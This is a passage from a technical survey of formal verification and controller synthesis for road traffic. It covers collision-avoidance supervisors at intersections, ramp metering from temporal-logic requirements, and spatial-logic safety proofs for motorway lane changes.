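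### From a safe state to a timetable

*Efficient Algorithms for Collision Avoidance at Intersections* (Colombo and Del Vecchio, 2012) avoids the grid by checking only whether the state the supervisor has just predicted is safe, instead of computing all safe states. This check is equivalent to deciding whether some schedule lets the cars share the conflict area.

For each car $j$, let $R_j$ be the earliest time at which it can enter the area, with full throttle, and $D_j$ the latest, with full braking. The latest time is finite because the model gives every car a minimum speed above zero. Let $P_j$ be the time the car needs to get through. The state is safe exactly if there are entry times $T_j$ with

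$$R_j \leq T_j \leq D_j$$

for every car, and for every pair of cars $i$ and $j$

$$T_i + P_i \leq T_j \quad\text{or}\quad T_j + P_j \leq T_i$$

Any collision-free drive has entry times that satisfy both conditions. The converse, that any entry times satisfying both conditions can be achieved by a collision-free drive, requires two properties of the cars. More throttle must never leave a car further back, which is the same monotonicity that car following has, and small changes in the input must cause only small changes in position. A car that can arrive after 3 s or after 6 s can then arrive at any time in between by using an input between the two extremes, so every entry time in the window is achievable.

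Suppose three cars approach a merge point, and each occupies it for 2 s. Car A can enter between 0 and 3 s from now, B between 1 and 3 s, and C between 1 and 6 s. In the table, each car enters as early as possible given its place in the order.

| Order | Entry times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 2, 4 s | works |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 5 s | works |
| A, C, B | 0, 2, 4 s | B is too late |
| B, C, A | 1, 3, 5 s | A is too late |
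| C, A, B | 1, 3, 5 s | B is too late |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 5 s | A is too late |

Two orders work, so the state is safe. If C also had to enter by 3 s, no order would work, because the third car to enter must wait for the other two to pass and cannot enter before 4 s. A collision would then be unavoidable, even though all three cars may still be well short of the merge.

The example also shows when the supervisor overrides the drivers. Measured on a fixed clock, the windows can only shrink as the cars drive, because accelerating rules out late arrivals and braking rules out early ones. Suppose A enters at once, B is on course to enter at 2 s, and the driver of C keeps accelerating. The supervisor allows C's latest possible entry to fall from 6 s to 5.5 s, then to 5 s. It overrides the drivers when one more step of acceleration would bring that time below 4 s, because no timetable would then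 remain.

Whenever the supervisor lets the drivers continue, it stores inputs that carry out the timetable it has found, and it applies them when it has to override. If the starting state is safe, the supervisor always has a safe input, a property called non-blocking, because a timetable that worked at one step still works at the next if the cars have followed it. The guarantee allows the supervisor to override all the cars it controls, including those whose drivers did nothing unusual.

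### Why finding a timetable can be hard

In scheduling terms, the conflict area is a machine that handles one job at a time, and the cars are the jobs. With arbitrary time windows and job lengths, this scheduling problem is NP-hard, and Colombo and Del Vecchio prove that deciding whether a state is safe is also NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from fitting jobs of different lengths into limited time. Suppose one car has to enter at exactly 10 s and needs 1 s to pass. Five slow vehicles need 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, and all must be through by 21 s. That leaves 10 s before the fixed car and 10 s after it. The five vehicles need all 20 s, so they have to split into two groups that each take exactly 10 s. The vehicles that need 4 and 6 s can form one group, and those that need 2, 3 and 5 s can form the other. With many vehicles, no known method always finds such a split quickly.

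If all the cars need the same time, this difficulty disappears because it no longer matters which car fills which slot. Ahn and colleagues use an algorithm for this case that Garey and others published in 1981. It gives the free slot to the waiting car with the earliest deadline, but this rule alone can fail. Suppose each car takes 2 s, X may enter at any time from 0 to 10 s, and Y must enter at exactly 1 s. At time 0 only X is ready, so X enters and blocks the area until 2 s. The algorithm prevents this by first computing forbidden regions, periods when no car may enter. Because of Y, no car may enter before 1 s, so X waits, Y enters at 1 s and X enters at 3 s. For $n$ cars, the algorithm takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations.

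Cars on a single-lane ramp cannot overtake each other, and neither can the cars in the lane they are joining, so six cars on each can enter in only 924 different orders, compared with 479 million for 12 cars on 12 separate paths. A program can avoid trying all 924 by filling in a table with the earliest time by which the first $i$ ramp cars and the first $j$ main-lane cars can have passed. Each entry follows from at most two earlier ones, and the table for 12 cars has 49 entries. This works as long as a car's window doesn't depend on how the car in front of it drives, which isn't true in dense traffic.

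### Trading some freedom for speed

Real cars take different times to cross, because a car that arrives late has usually braked and enters slowly. To use the fast algorithm anyway, Ahn and colleagues assign every controlled car the longest crossing time any of them could need, $\theta_{\max}$. The algorithm then produces an order of entry, and the supervisor checks this order using the cars' true crossing times. If the order fails while the supervisor is overriding, the supervisor returns to the order from the previous step, which Ahn and colleagues prove still works.

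This supervisor never permits an unsafe input, but it sometimes intervenes when it didn't have to. The researchers bound the loss by describing a larger conflict area. If the real area runs from $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$ along the path of car $j$, the enlarged one ends at

$$\hat\beta_j = \alpha_j + \theta_{\max}\, v_{j,\max}$$

where $v_{j,\max}$ is the car's top speed. Whenever the fast check finds no timetable, no input could have guaranteed that the cars stay apart in the enlarged area. With a longest crossing time of 2 s and a top speed of 13.9 m/s, a conflict area of 5 m grows to nearly 28 m. That is a loose bound, and in a simulation with six vehicles the approximate supervisor did not override the drivers more than the exact one.

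### Cars the supervisor cannot control

An uncontrolled car also needs the conflict area but does not follow a timetable. The supervisor measures its position and speed, computes the earliest time it could enter and the latest time it could leave, and keeps the area free for the whole interval. Suppose a fourth car, D, could be at the merge at any time between 6 and 9 s. The order A, B, C still works because C leaves at 6 s, but the order B, A, C no longer does. If D could arrive at 5 s, there would be no safe timetable.

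How long the conflict area stays blocked depends on what the supervisor assumes about the uncontrolled driver. In the simulations by Ahn and colleagues, uncontrolled drivers accelerate or brake by at most 0.5 m/s², while controlled cars can manage 2.5 m/s². Ignoring drag and measurement errors, an uncontrolled car 50 m away at 10 m/s could then be in a 5 m conflict area between 4.5 and 6.6 s later, which blocks the area for about 2 s. If it could brake and accelerate as hard as the controlled cars, within the same speed limits of 1.39 and 13.9 m/s, the interval would run from 3.8 to about 29 s and block the area for about 25 s. An assumption that covers everything a driver might do would therefore bring the crossing almost to a standstill, but the milder assumption no longer holds once an uncontrolled driver brakes hard.

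Measurement errors widen the intervals further. The supervisor keeps a range of possible positions and speeds for each car, and narrows it at every step by comparing the new measurement with its prediction. Because of monotonicity, it only has to simulate the two ends of the range. A car counts as entering when its foremost possible position reaches the area, and as leaving when its rearmost possible position is past it. The position errors in the simulations were up to 3 m, more than half the length of the area.

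The team also ran the exact supervisor in a laboratory on three radio-controlled cars whose paths crossed at one point on a 6 m square. The supervisor could override two of the cars, and a person drove the third.

### Several conflict areas

In a real intersection the paths cross at many points, and treating the whole junction as one conflict area would let only one car in at a time. *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (Ahn, 2015) models each crossing point as a separate area. Scheduling the cars then becomes a job-shop problem, in which each car is a job and visits several conflict areas, the machines, in a given sequence. A single order of the cars is no longer enough to describe the solution, because A may go before B at one point, B before C at another, and C before A at a third.

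For each pair of cars that share an area, a 0-or-1 variable specifies which goes first. The paths are fixed, so the number of these variables does not grow with the length of the manoeuvre, unlike in Frese's integer programs.

The remaining obstacle is acceleration. How soon a car can reach its second conflict area depends on its speed at the first, and the relation is not linear. Ahn obtained a linear program by assuming that cars can change speed instantly. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016), in *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, keep the realistic dynamics and put two linear programs around the problem:

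- The optimistic program lets cars jump between speeds. If even this finds no timetable, the state is unsafe.
- The pessimistic program makes every car drive at full throttle once it is inside the intersection, so that the time of its first entry determines all the later ones. If this finds a timetable, the state is safe.

When the first program finds a timetable and the second doesn't, the question remains undecided. The two programs work like the optimistic and pessimistic abstractions of Saoud and colleagues. Ahn and Del Vecchio's supervisor uses the pessimistic program, so it overrides the drivers in undecided cases. Ahn and Del Vecchio bound each program's error by shrinking or enlarging the conflict areas.

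Their largest simulation has 20 cars, 48 conflict areas and 120 passages of a car through an area. The layout combines features of the 20 worst crash locations in Massachusetts, and every driver holds the throttle fully open. Spreading 120 passages over 48 areas requires at least 96 decisions about which car of a pair goes first, or about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. The solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, and it stops at the first workable timetable instead of looking for the best. The following table compares the simulations, which ran in MATLAB on personal computers with 3.1 GHz processors.

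| Supervisor | Vehicles | Conflict areas | Longest time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, exact | 4 controlled, 2 uncontrolled | 1 | 0.067 s |
| Ahn and colleagues, approximate | 4 controlled, 2 uncontrolled | 1 | 0.011 s |
| Ahn and colleagues, approximate | 12 controlled, 2 uncontrolled | 1 | 0.033 s |
| Ahn and Del Vecchio | 20 controlled | 48 | 0.05 s |

All four stay within the 0.1 s step, but the exact supervisor exceeded it with 12 controlled cars. Only the approximate method of Ahn and colleagues has a proof that its computing time grows moderately with the number of cars. An integer program can take far longer on some arrangements of cars than on those tested, and a supervisor that misses its deadline gives no guarantee for that step.

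The simulation with 20 cars has no uncontrolled vehicles, measurement errors or disturbances, and the simulations that include these have only one conflict area. The 20 cars may also slow down to 1 m/s, which gives the solver a wide range of entry times to choose from. A car travelling at 5 m/s, 20 m from its first conflict area, can enter it at any time between about 2.6 and 16 s later. On a motorway, a car that is 200 m from a merge and has to stay between 20 and 30 m/s has a window of only 3.3 s. If each car needs the merge point for 2 s, at most two cars can enter during that window.

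### What changes on a highway

A crossing is finished once a car has left the conflict area, but merged cars continue in the same lane, and a timetable for the merge point does not cover the road beyond it. If one car enters at 20 m/s and the next follows 2 s later at 30 m/s, the second starts 40 m behind and reaches the first after 4 s. Both groups of simulations assume one car per lane and leave out rear-end collisions. Colombo and Del Vecchio included these collisions in later work, and Ahn and Del Vecchio expect the same approach to work for several conflict areas.

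Lane changes are a bigger problem, because the reduction depends on fixed paths. A car on a fixed path affects the others only through when it arrives. A car that may change lanes anywhere along 300 m of road also chooses where its path meets theirs, so there is no fixed list of conflict areas to schedule. One could limit each car to, say, ten places for its lane change and solve a scheduling problem for each combination, but six such cars would give a million problems, and the number again grows exponentially with the number of cars.

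Steering also breaks the monotonicity needed to compute a timetable from arrival windows. More throttle always moves a car further along its path, and there is always a safe manoeuvre between an early and a late arrival. Steering gives no such ordering, so there may be no safe manoeuvre between passing on the left and passing on the right. The scheduling approach therefore suits a ramp that joins the highway at a fixed point, where the cars on the main road keep their lane. If a driver on the main road moves over to make room, the supervisor has to fix that car's new path before it can compute a timetable.

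## Controlling access to a highway from temporal logic requirements

Ramp metering uses a traffic light on an on-ramp to limit how many cars may enter the highway. It needs only a model that counts the cars on each stretch of road. Such a model does not include individual paths, so it cannot be used to steer a car or to make a timetable for a merge point, which requires cars with fixed paths. Coogan and Arcak (2014), in *Freeway traffic control from linear temporal logic specifications*, compute metering strategies from a model of this kind and requirements in LTL.

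### Supply and demand

The model divides the roads into one-way stretches called links. Its state is the number of cars $x_i$ on each link, which it treats as a fluid, so a link can hold 12.5 cars. Two functions limit how many cars move from one link to the next in a time step. Demand $D$ is the number that would leave a link if the road ahead were empty, and supply $S$ is the number that a link can accept:

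$$D(x) = \min\{c,\; v x\}, \qquad S(x) = w\,(\bar x - x)$$

Coogan and Arcak (2018), in *A Benchmark Problem in Transportation Networks*, give typical values for a two-lane link one mile long and time steps of 30 seconds. The capacity $c$ is 40 cars per step, $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 1/6, and the link is full at $\bar x = 320$ cars. In light traffic, half of the cars on a link therefore leave in each step. Supply equals the capacity of 40 when the link holds 80 cars, and a link with more than 80 counts as congested.

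At a merge, let link 1 be the highway before the ramp, link 2 the ramp and link 3 the highway after it. A quarter of the cars leaving link 1 take an exit, and the rest continue to link 3. The meter lets at most $u$ cars off the ramp in each step. The numbers of cars leaving links 1 and 2 are

$$\text{out}_1 = \min\Big\{D(x_1),\; \frac{S(x_3)}{0.75}\Big\}, \qquad \text{out}_2 = \min\{D(x_2),\; 5\,S(x_3),\; u\}$$

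and with $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the cars that arrive from outside, the next state is

$$x_1' = x_1 - \text{out}_1 + d_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 - \text{out}_2 + d_2, \qquad x_3' = x_3 - D(x_3) + 0.75\,\text{out}_1 + \text{out}_2$$

With the factor 5, traffic from the ramp can take at most five sixths of the free space on link 3 and traffic from the highway one sixth, so link 3 can never overfill.

Suppose links 1 and 3 hold 80 cars each and the ramp holds 24. In every step, 40 cars arrive on link 1 and 12 on the ramp. Link 3 passes on 40 cars and receives 30 from link 1, which leaves room for 10 from the ramp. If the meter admits 10, link 3 stays at 80 and the ramp queue grows by 2 cars per step, or 240 an hour.

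Without a meter, link 3 gains 2 cars per step. After 15 minutes it holds 140 cars and begins to slow traffic leaving link 1. It levels off at 152 cars, where it accepts only 28 per step from link 1. The total leaving link 1 falls from 40 to about 37 per step, which also delays drivers heading for the exit. About 80 fewer cars an hour reach the exit, although link 3 carries as many as before. Metering can therefore increase how many cars a highway serves, even though it makes some of them wait.

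### Traffic objectives as formulas

Kim (2019), in *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition*, a doctoral thesis, names three typical objectives for a traffic controller: to prevent severe congestion, to keep clearing the queues on ramps, and to make any congestion that does appear dissipate. With thresholds suited to the example, they become

$$\Box\,(x_3 \leq 80), \qquad \Box\Diamond\,(x_2 \leq 30), \qquad \Box\,\big(x_3 > 140 \rightarrow \Diamond\,(x_3 \leq 80)\big)$$

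If the highway may be jammed at the start, the designer can replace the first formula with $\Diamond\Box\,(x_3 \leq 80)$, which requires link 3 to eventually become free of congestion and stay that way.

If 12 cars arrive on the ramp in every step, no strategy can satisfy the first two formulas together, because the highway has room for only 10 of them. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on arrivals. A meter set permanently to 10 satisfies both formulas if at most 10 cars arrive on the ramp and 40 on link 1 in any step, and if the ramp starts with at most 30 cars and link 3 with at most 80. *A Physics-Based Finite-State Abstraction for Traffic Congestion Control* (2021) also uses LTL for physical conditions, such as that traffic density is never negative.

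### Bounding a whole box with two evaluations

The abstraction divides the possible counts on each link into intervals. A box is a choice of one interval for every link, and it serves the same purpose as a cell in the gap example. For every box and every setting of the meters, the abstraction has to list the boxes that may come next.

The 2014 method relies on the flow equations being piecewise affine, meaning that the state space splits into regions with a linear update in each. The method can therefore compute exactly where a box goes in one step. However, the result is usually a skewed shape with many faces, and Coogan and colleagues point out that the computation needed to handle such shapes grows exponentially with the number of links.

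A highway with only on-ramps allows a shortcut because its traffic is monotone, meaning that with the meters fixed, extra cars on any link never reduce the number of cars on any link one step later. The emptiest corner of the box with the fewest arrivals therefore gives a lower bound for every link, and the fullest corner with the most arrivals gives an upper bound.

This fails where a highway forks. Drivers bound for different branches queue in the same lanes, so a jam on one branch also holds up traffic for the other. Researchers have observed this even on wide highways. An extra car on the left branch can therefore reduce the number of cars on the right branch one step later.

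Traffic at a fork is still mixed monotone, which means that one can separate the increasing effects from the decreasing ones. Let $F(x)$ be the state that follows $x$. The system is mixed monotone if there is a function $f(x,y)$ that never decreases as $x$ grows, never increases as $y$ grows, and satisfies $f(x,x) = F(x)$. To construct $f$ for a road network, take the update equation of each link and replace $x$ by $y$ for those links whose cars reduce the result. In *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, Coogan and Arcak prove that two evaluations of $f$ bound a whole box. For every state $x$ in the box from $a$ to $b$,

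$$f(a,b) \;\leq\; f(x,b) \;\leq\; F(x) \;\leq\; f(b,x) \;\leq\; f(b,a)$$

The value can only rise when the larger $x$ replaces $a$ in the first position and the smaller $x$ replaces $b$ in the second. The other half of the chain and the extension to uncertain arrivals follow by the same argument. The number of evaluations is two, regardless of how many links the network has.

Coogan and colleagues work through a small case in which link 1 forks into links 2 and 3, with half of link 1's cars going each way. Each branch can accept $50 - x$ cars per step. At most 20 cars can leave link 1 in a step, 5 can leave link 2 and 30 can leave link 3.

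| Link | Cars now | Arrivals from outside | Bounds one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 20–30 |
| 2 | 15–30 | 5–8 | 20–43 |
| 3 | 30–45 | 0–5 | 10–25 |

For link 2, the update is

$$x_2' = x_2 - \min\{x_2, 5\} + \min\{10,\; 50 - x_2,\; 50 - x_3\} + d_2$$

Cars on link 3 can only reduce this number, so the lower bound uses the smallest count on link 2 and the largest on link 3, giving $15 - 5 + 5 + 5 = 20$. The upper bound uses the largest count on link 2 and the smallest on link 3, giving $30 - 5 + 10 + 8 = 43$.

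Treating the fork as monotone and evaluating only the emptiest and fullest corners would give a range of 25 to 38 for link 2. Real traffic can fall below 25 or above 38, so the abstraction would miss some transitions and its guarantee could not be relied on.

Each bound in the table is exact, in that some state in the box reaches it, but the bounds do not all occur together. Link 2 drops to 20 cars only if link 3 starts with 45, and then at least 20 cars remain on link 3. Link 3 drops to 10 only if it starts with 30. The box of successors therefore contains combinations that never happen, and these make the strategy more cautious than necessary. However, the successor boxes can be found just by comparing intervals, one link at a time.

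False loops from a box to itself can make synthesis fail for reachability requirements, and Coogan and Arcak use the same bounds to remove some of them. They compute the successors of a box, keep only the part that overlaps the box, and repeat. Suppose a link loses 10 cars per step and its box covers counts from 100 up to 120. After one step the range is 90 to 110, of which 100 to 110 is inside the box. After another step that part has also left the box, so traffic can't stay there forever.

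### A controller that remembers

Once the list of successors is complete, the controller has to win a game, as it did for the gap between two cars, but some traffic objectives now depend on what happened earlier. For example, when link 3 holds 100 cars, the third formula requires nothing yet if the number has risen from 80, but if it has fallen from 150, the controller must still reduce it to 80.

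Coogan and colleagues handle this with a Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the sequence of traffic states and tracks progress towards the requirement. Software generates the automaton from the formula. For the third objective, it needs two modes, "clear" and "jam to resolve". It switches to "jam to resolve" when link 3 exceeds 140 cars and back to "clear" when the count is 80 or less. The traffic meets the requirement if and only if the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often. For other formulas, the automaton may also have modes that it must visit only finitely often. In the worst case, the number of modes grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as does the complexity of LTL synthesis in general.

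The game's positions are pairs of a box and a mode, and solving it takes time polynomial in the number of boxes, modes and transitions. The result is a finite-memory controller with two lookup tables. At each step, it looks up the metering rates for the current box and mode in one table and the next mode in the other. The sensors only need to detect which interval each link is in.

A metering rate can take any value in a range, but the game can only use a finite list of rates. With five rates per ramp, four ramps have 625 joint settings. Coogan and Arcak, in *Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems with Discrete and Continuous Inputs*, extend the method to inputs that vary continuously.

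### Five links, eight links, ten links

Coogan and colleagues report detailed timings for a network of city streets. The network has traffic lights instead of ramp meters, but its flow equations have the same form. It has five links that hold up to 40 cars each, and three signals with eight joint settings. In each 15-second step, either up to 15 cars arrive on link 1, or up to 15 arrive on each of links 4 and 5.

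The requirement is that the left and right signals must each turn red again and again. The queues on the three entry links must eventually drop to 30 cars or fewer and stay there. Whenever either inner link holds more than 30 cars, both must later hold 10 or fewer at the same time.

Six intervals for each entry link and four for each inner link give 3,456 boxes. Building the abstraction took 35 seconds on a laptop, and each box had an average of 74 possible successors for a given signal setting. Because the requirement also applies to the signals, each state must include their last setting, which raises the number of states to 27,648. The automaton has 29 modes, so the game has about 800,000 positions. Solving it took 43 minutes. The exact method for piecewise affine systems would have needed up to 96 million intersections of many-sided shapes just to find the transitions.

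The resulting controller meets the requirement from every starting state. Coogan and colleagues also simulated it with random, mostly heavy arrivals and compared it with a fixed signal cycle that repeats every four steps. With the same arrivals, the synthesised controller adjusted the central signal to the traffic and kept the entry queues under control, while the fixed cycle did not bring them down to 30 and keep them there.

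In *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, Coogan and Arcak treat a network with eight links and two signals. The piecewise affine method can't handle this network because its demand follows a smooth curve instead of straight segments. Their abstraction has 3,600 boxes and took 43.8 seconds to build. That is fewer than three intervals per link on average, so the controller can distinguish little more than short, medium and long queues. The largest example, from Coogan and Arcak's *Formal Synthesis For Traffic Control*, is a row of city intersections with ten links. One of its requirements keeps a signal on the cross street for at least two steps in a row, so that pedestrians can cross.

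### The cost of another link

These models do not grow with the number of cars. The five-link network can hold 200 cars, and if each link were ten times as long, with intervals ten times as wide, it could hold 2,000 with the same number of boxes. The cost depends on the number of links instead. With $K$ intervals per link and $L$ links, the number of boxes is

$$K^L$$

With six intervals per link, there are 7,776 boxes for five links and about 60 million for ten. A highway of $N$ links with a ramp at each junction between them has $2N - 1$ links, counting the ramps. Five miles of highway with four on-ramps therefore has nine links and about 10 million boxes. In 2018, Coogan and Arcak put the limit of formal methods for such networks at about ten links.

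With mixed monotonicity, each box takes little computation to process, but the number of boxes stays the same. Designers can use somewhat fewer boxes by choosing wide intervals where precision matters little, such as for nearly empty roads. Better-shaped boxes probably won't remove the exponential growth either, given the lower bound that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer proved in 2025.

Storing the model one link at a time also helps, since the next vehicle count on a link depends only on that link and its neighbours. But Kim found that the controller cannot be divided by link, because the right setting for one signal may depend on every queue in the network. The number of joint signal settings also grows exponentially with the length of the road, and synthesis became intractable for a long row of intersections.

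A higher metering rate adds cars to the highway but removes them from the ramp, so a highway with ramp meters is not monotone in its input. The two abstractions that Saoud and colleagues published in 2026 therefore cannot be used directly to check whether synthesis failed because the intervals were too coarse.

### Promises between parts of the network

Splitting the network reduces the computation much more. With six intervals per link, two networks of five links have 15,552 boxes in total, while a single network of ten links has about 60 million. Highway networks are often already divided this way. In California, a state agency runs the ramp meters and the cities run the traffic lights on the streets that lead to them.

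Two controllers that work separately may fail when connected. Kim describes a metered ramp in San Jose whose queue can spill back into the intersection behind it when the highway is congested. In a study of this site, delay at the intersection fell once the traffic light timing accounted for how full the ramp was.

Compositional synthesis computes a controller for each part of the network and connects the controllers through guarantees. The street controller guarantees that it will send at most a certain number of cars to the ramp per step, and the ramp controller guarantees that it will keep a certain amount of space free. Each controller meets its own requirement and guarantee as long as the other meets its guarantee. *Assume-guarantee contracts and controller synthesis for vehicular traffic networks* applies this to traffic lights with LTL requirements.

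The argument could easily be circular, because each controller's guarantee depends on the other's. Kim avoids this by starting from a bound that holds unconditionally and deriving tighter bounds from it. Suppose the ramp controller guarantees that if at most $p$ cars arrive per step, the queue never exceeds $10 + p/2$. The street controller guarantees that if the queue never exceeds $q$, the streets build up no large backlog and send at most $4 + q/2$ cars per step.

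The streets cannot carry more than 40 cars per step, so the queue never exceeds 30. The streets therefore send at most 19 cars per step, the queue never exceeds 19.5, and so on. The bounds converge to 12 cars per step and a queue of 16. Kim proves that the combined network satisfies the limit of such a sequence if the guarantees vary continuously with the bounds. If an increase in one bound caused a larger increase in the other, the sequence would not converge, and the guarantees would be of little use.

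Because a fixed promise has to allow for the worst conditions of the day, Kim also developed promises that change while the system is running, and demonstrated them on a ramp meter and the adjacent streets.

Sadraddini, Rudan and Belta (2017), in *Formal Synthesis of Distributed Optimal Traffic Control Policies*, use promises that vary over time and no boxes. Their example network, which resembles Boston and Cambridge, has 84 links and three bridges between its two halves. With six intervals per link, it would have about $10^{65}$ boxes. Their requirements can include deadlines. For example, all the lights at one intersection must turn red together within six steps so that pedestrians can cross diagonally.

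The main requirement is that every link always has space for the cars that want to enter it. As long as this holds, neither branch of a fork blocks the other and the traffic is monotone, so a plan that works for the largest possible arrivals also works for any smaller ones. *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2017) shows that under such conditions a schedule fixed in advance is enough to satisfy the requirement, and that if no such schedule exists, a strategy that reacts to traffic almost never exists either.

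The promises therefore come from solving a mixed-integer linear program for the whole network in advance. Each part of the network then plans its own signals a few steps ahead to minimise delay while keeping its promises. The method scales further than a grid of boxes, but the program that finds the promises must still cover every link at once and, like Frese's integer programs, can be slow to solve in the worst case.

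### What a count of cars leaves out

A link with 80 cars has, on average, one car every 40 m in each of its two lanes. The model's state is the same even if two of those cars are 3 m apart and about to collide. Coogan and colleagues state that the model does not guarantee safety from collisions. It also leaves out lane changes. A car moves from the ramp to the highway between one step and the next, whether or not there is a gap for it. A meter that admits 10 cars per 30 seconds sends one car towards the merge every 3 seconds, and the drivers or another controller must find the gaps.

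The guarantee about congestion depends on the flow model, which treats all vehicles alike, although a truck takes up more space than a car. The model also assumes that a jammed link still passes on 40 cars per step. On real highways, throughput often drops when a jam forms and recovers only after density falls well below the level at which the jam began. A strategy proven to clear every jam in the model may therefore fail to do so on a real highway.

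Bad weather or an accident can also reduce capacity. If the capacity of link 3 in the merge example drops from 40 to 36, a meter setting that would have kept the link at 80 cars lets that number grow by 4 per step. A designer can treat such losses as a further disturbance. Reducing a link's capacity always leaves more cars on that link and fewer on the links after it, so two evaluations still bound each box. The boxes then have more successors, and the strategy has to keep fewer cars on the highway even at normal capacity so that it stays safe if capacity drops.

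## Lane-change controllers that look only at nearby cars

Researchers at the University of Oldenburg and their colleagues designed a controller for motorway lane changes that each car runs for itself, using only information about nearby cars. Their safety proof covers any number of cars because it only requires comparing two cars at a time. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) introduced the model and the first version of the proof.

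### Reserved and claimed space

The model's road has a fixed number of infinitely long lanes, all running in the same direction. A traffic snapshot records each car's position, speed and acceleration at one moment, along with the lanes the car reserves and the lane it claims, if any. A reservation starts at the car's rear bumper and covers the car and its braking distance. Traffic is safe if no two reservations overlap. This condition is stricter than avoiding collisions, because a car violates it by following the car ahead more closely than its own braking distance.

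A claim is a formal turn signal. It marks the space that the car would like to reserve on a neighbouring lane, and it is as long as the car's reservation. Unlike reservations, claims may overlap with each other and with other cars' reservations. To change lanes, a car follows four steps:

1. It claims space on the neighbouring lane.
2. If the claim overlaps with another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws it and stays in its lane.
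3. Otherwise, the car turns the claim into a reservation within a set time. It now holds space on both lanes and moves over.
4. Once it has moved over, it releases the old lane.

Suppose every car is 5 m long and drives at 25 m/s. Braking at 7.8 m/s² takes about 40 m, so each reservation is 45 m long. Car A has its rear bumper at 100 m and wants to move to the next lane, where car E is at 40 m and car B at 150 m. A's claim covers 100 to 145 m, E's reservation ends at 85 m and B's begins at 150 m, so A may change lanes. If E were at 60 m, its reservation would end at 105 m and A would have to withdraw its claim.

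### A logic for one car's view

A car checks these conditions only within its view, a stretch of road ahead and behind. The view must be long enough for a car with the weakest brakes to stop within it from top speed. The controller ignores cars outside the view, whereas Damm and colleagues' method replaces remote traffic with an abstraction.

Hilscher and colleagues write the conditions in multi-lane spatial logic (MLSL). Its basic formulas describe a piece of one lane: $re(c)$ means that car $c$ reserves the piece, $cl(c)$ that $c$ claims it, and $free$ that nobody does either. The operator $\frown$ joins pieces along the road, a second operator stacks neighbouring lanes, and angle brackets mean "somewhere in the view". In the example with E at 40 m, the formula

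$$\langle\, re(E) \frown free \frown cl(A) \,\rangle$$

is true, because E's reservation, 15 m of free road and A's claim follow one another on the target lane. The condition that makes a car withdraw its claim is

$$\exists c:\; c \neq \text{ego} \,\wedge\, \langle\, cl(\text{ego}) \wedge (re(c) \vee cl(c)) \,\rangle$$

This formula contains no distances or speeds. Hilscher and colleagues originally built length measurements into the logic and were surprised to find that neither the controllers nor the proofs used them. The proof for two-way roads in Hilscher, Linker and Olderog (2013), *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads*, does require lengths, because of oncoming traffic.

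The logic is too expressive for fully automatic checking. In *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, Linker and Hilscher prove that no program can decide every formula of a version extended with lengths and changes over time. They also give sound proof rules that people can use to prove individual statements.

### The proof for any number of cars

The proof proceeds by induction on the number of steps since the start. At the start no reservations overlap. Suppose that this still holds after $k$ steps. The next step can be one of the following:

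- Time passes or a car changes its acceleration. Each car has a distance controller, and the proof assumes that it keeps reservations apart.
- A car makes or withdraws a claim. No reservation changes.
- A car releases a lane. Its reservation shrinks, so no new overlap can appear.
- A car turns its claim into a reservation. Only this step could create an overlap.

Let E be the car that makes the reservation. Before the step, two statements hold for every other car $c$:

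$$\neg\langle\, re(E) \wedge re(c) \,\rangle \qquad\qquad \neg\langle\, cl(E) \wedge re(c) \,\rangle$$

The first is the induction hypothesis, and the second follows from the controller's check. After the step, E's reservation consists of its old reservation and its old claim. Since $c$'s reservation overlapped with neither, it does not overlap with the new reservation, which completes the induction.

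The proof does not depend on the number of cars. A thousand cars form 499,500 pairs, and the same short argument covers each pair. This avoids the exponential growth of grid abstractions because safety is a property of pairs and the proof does not require listing the states.

The proof depends on four assumptions. The traffic must start without overlaps, and every car needs both a working distance controller and the lane-change controller. Every car must also see the full reservations of the cars in its view, which means it must know their braking distances. The proof therefore does not cover traffic in which even one driver changes lanes without checking.

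### Computing the controller

Hilscher and colleagues wrote their controller by hand. *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017) instead derives one by synthesis, extending a conference paper from 2015. The method begins with a state machine describing everything a car could do, safe or not. A second machine marks the forbidden situations as Fail states. The algorithm combines the two machines and prunes the result with the same loop that removed unsafe cells in the car-following game, treating the other cars' actions as events that the controller cannot prevent. It also deletes states with no way out, leaving the least restrictive safe controller.

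In the simplest machine, which has no claims, a car drives in its lane, reserves the next one, moves over and releases the old lane. Suppose car A in lane 0 and car F in lane 2 both need the same stretch of lane 1. There are four relevant joint states: neither car has reserved the stretch, only A has, only F has, or both have, which is the Fail state. Pruning removes the two steps that lead to Fail, in which one car reserves the stretch after the other already has. The resulting rule is that a car may reserve only space that no other car has reserved.

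The rule is enough if only one car acts at a time, an assumption called interleaving that the 2011 proof also made. But cars decide independently, so A and F can both find the stretch free and reserve it at the same moment. Pruning this joint step requires pruning the two separate ones as well, because A cannot tell whether F is about to act. So when cars can act simultaneously, the only safe controller for this machine never lets either car reserve the stretch.

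### Why a claim has to come first

Claims solve the problem because each car announces a reservation before making it. Bochmann and colleagues add a claiming state to each car's machine, which gives nine joint states for two cars. The algorithm now removes every reservation that a car makes while the other car has claimed or reserved the same space. The table compares the results with and without claims when the cars may act simultaneously.

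| Step | No claims | A and F claim together | A claims one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both find the stretch free and reserve it | both claim | A claims |
| 2 | reservations overlap | each sees the other's claim and withdraws | A reserves while F claims |
| 3 | | both wait before trying again | F sees A's reservation and withdraws |

No other timing leads to an overlap. If one car claims later than the other, it finds the earlier car's claim or reservation when it checks. If they claim at the same time, each finds the other's claim. Dekker's algorithm, one of the earliest methods for letting two programs share a resource, works the same way.

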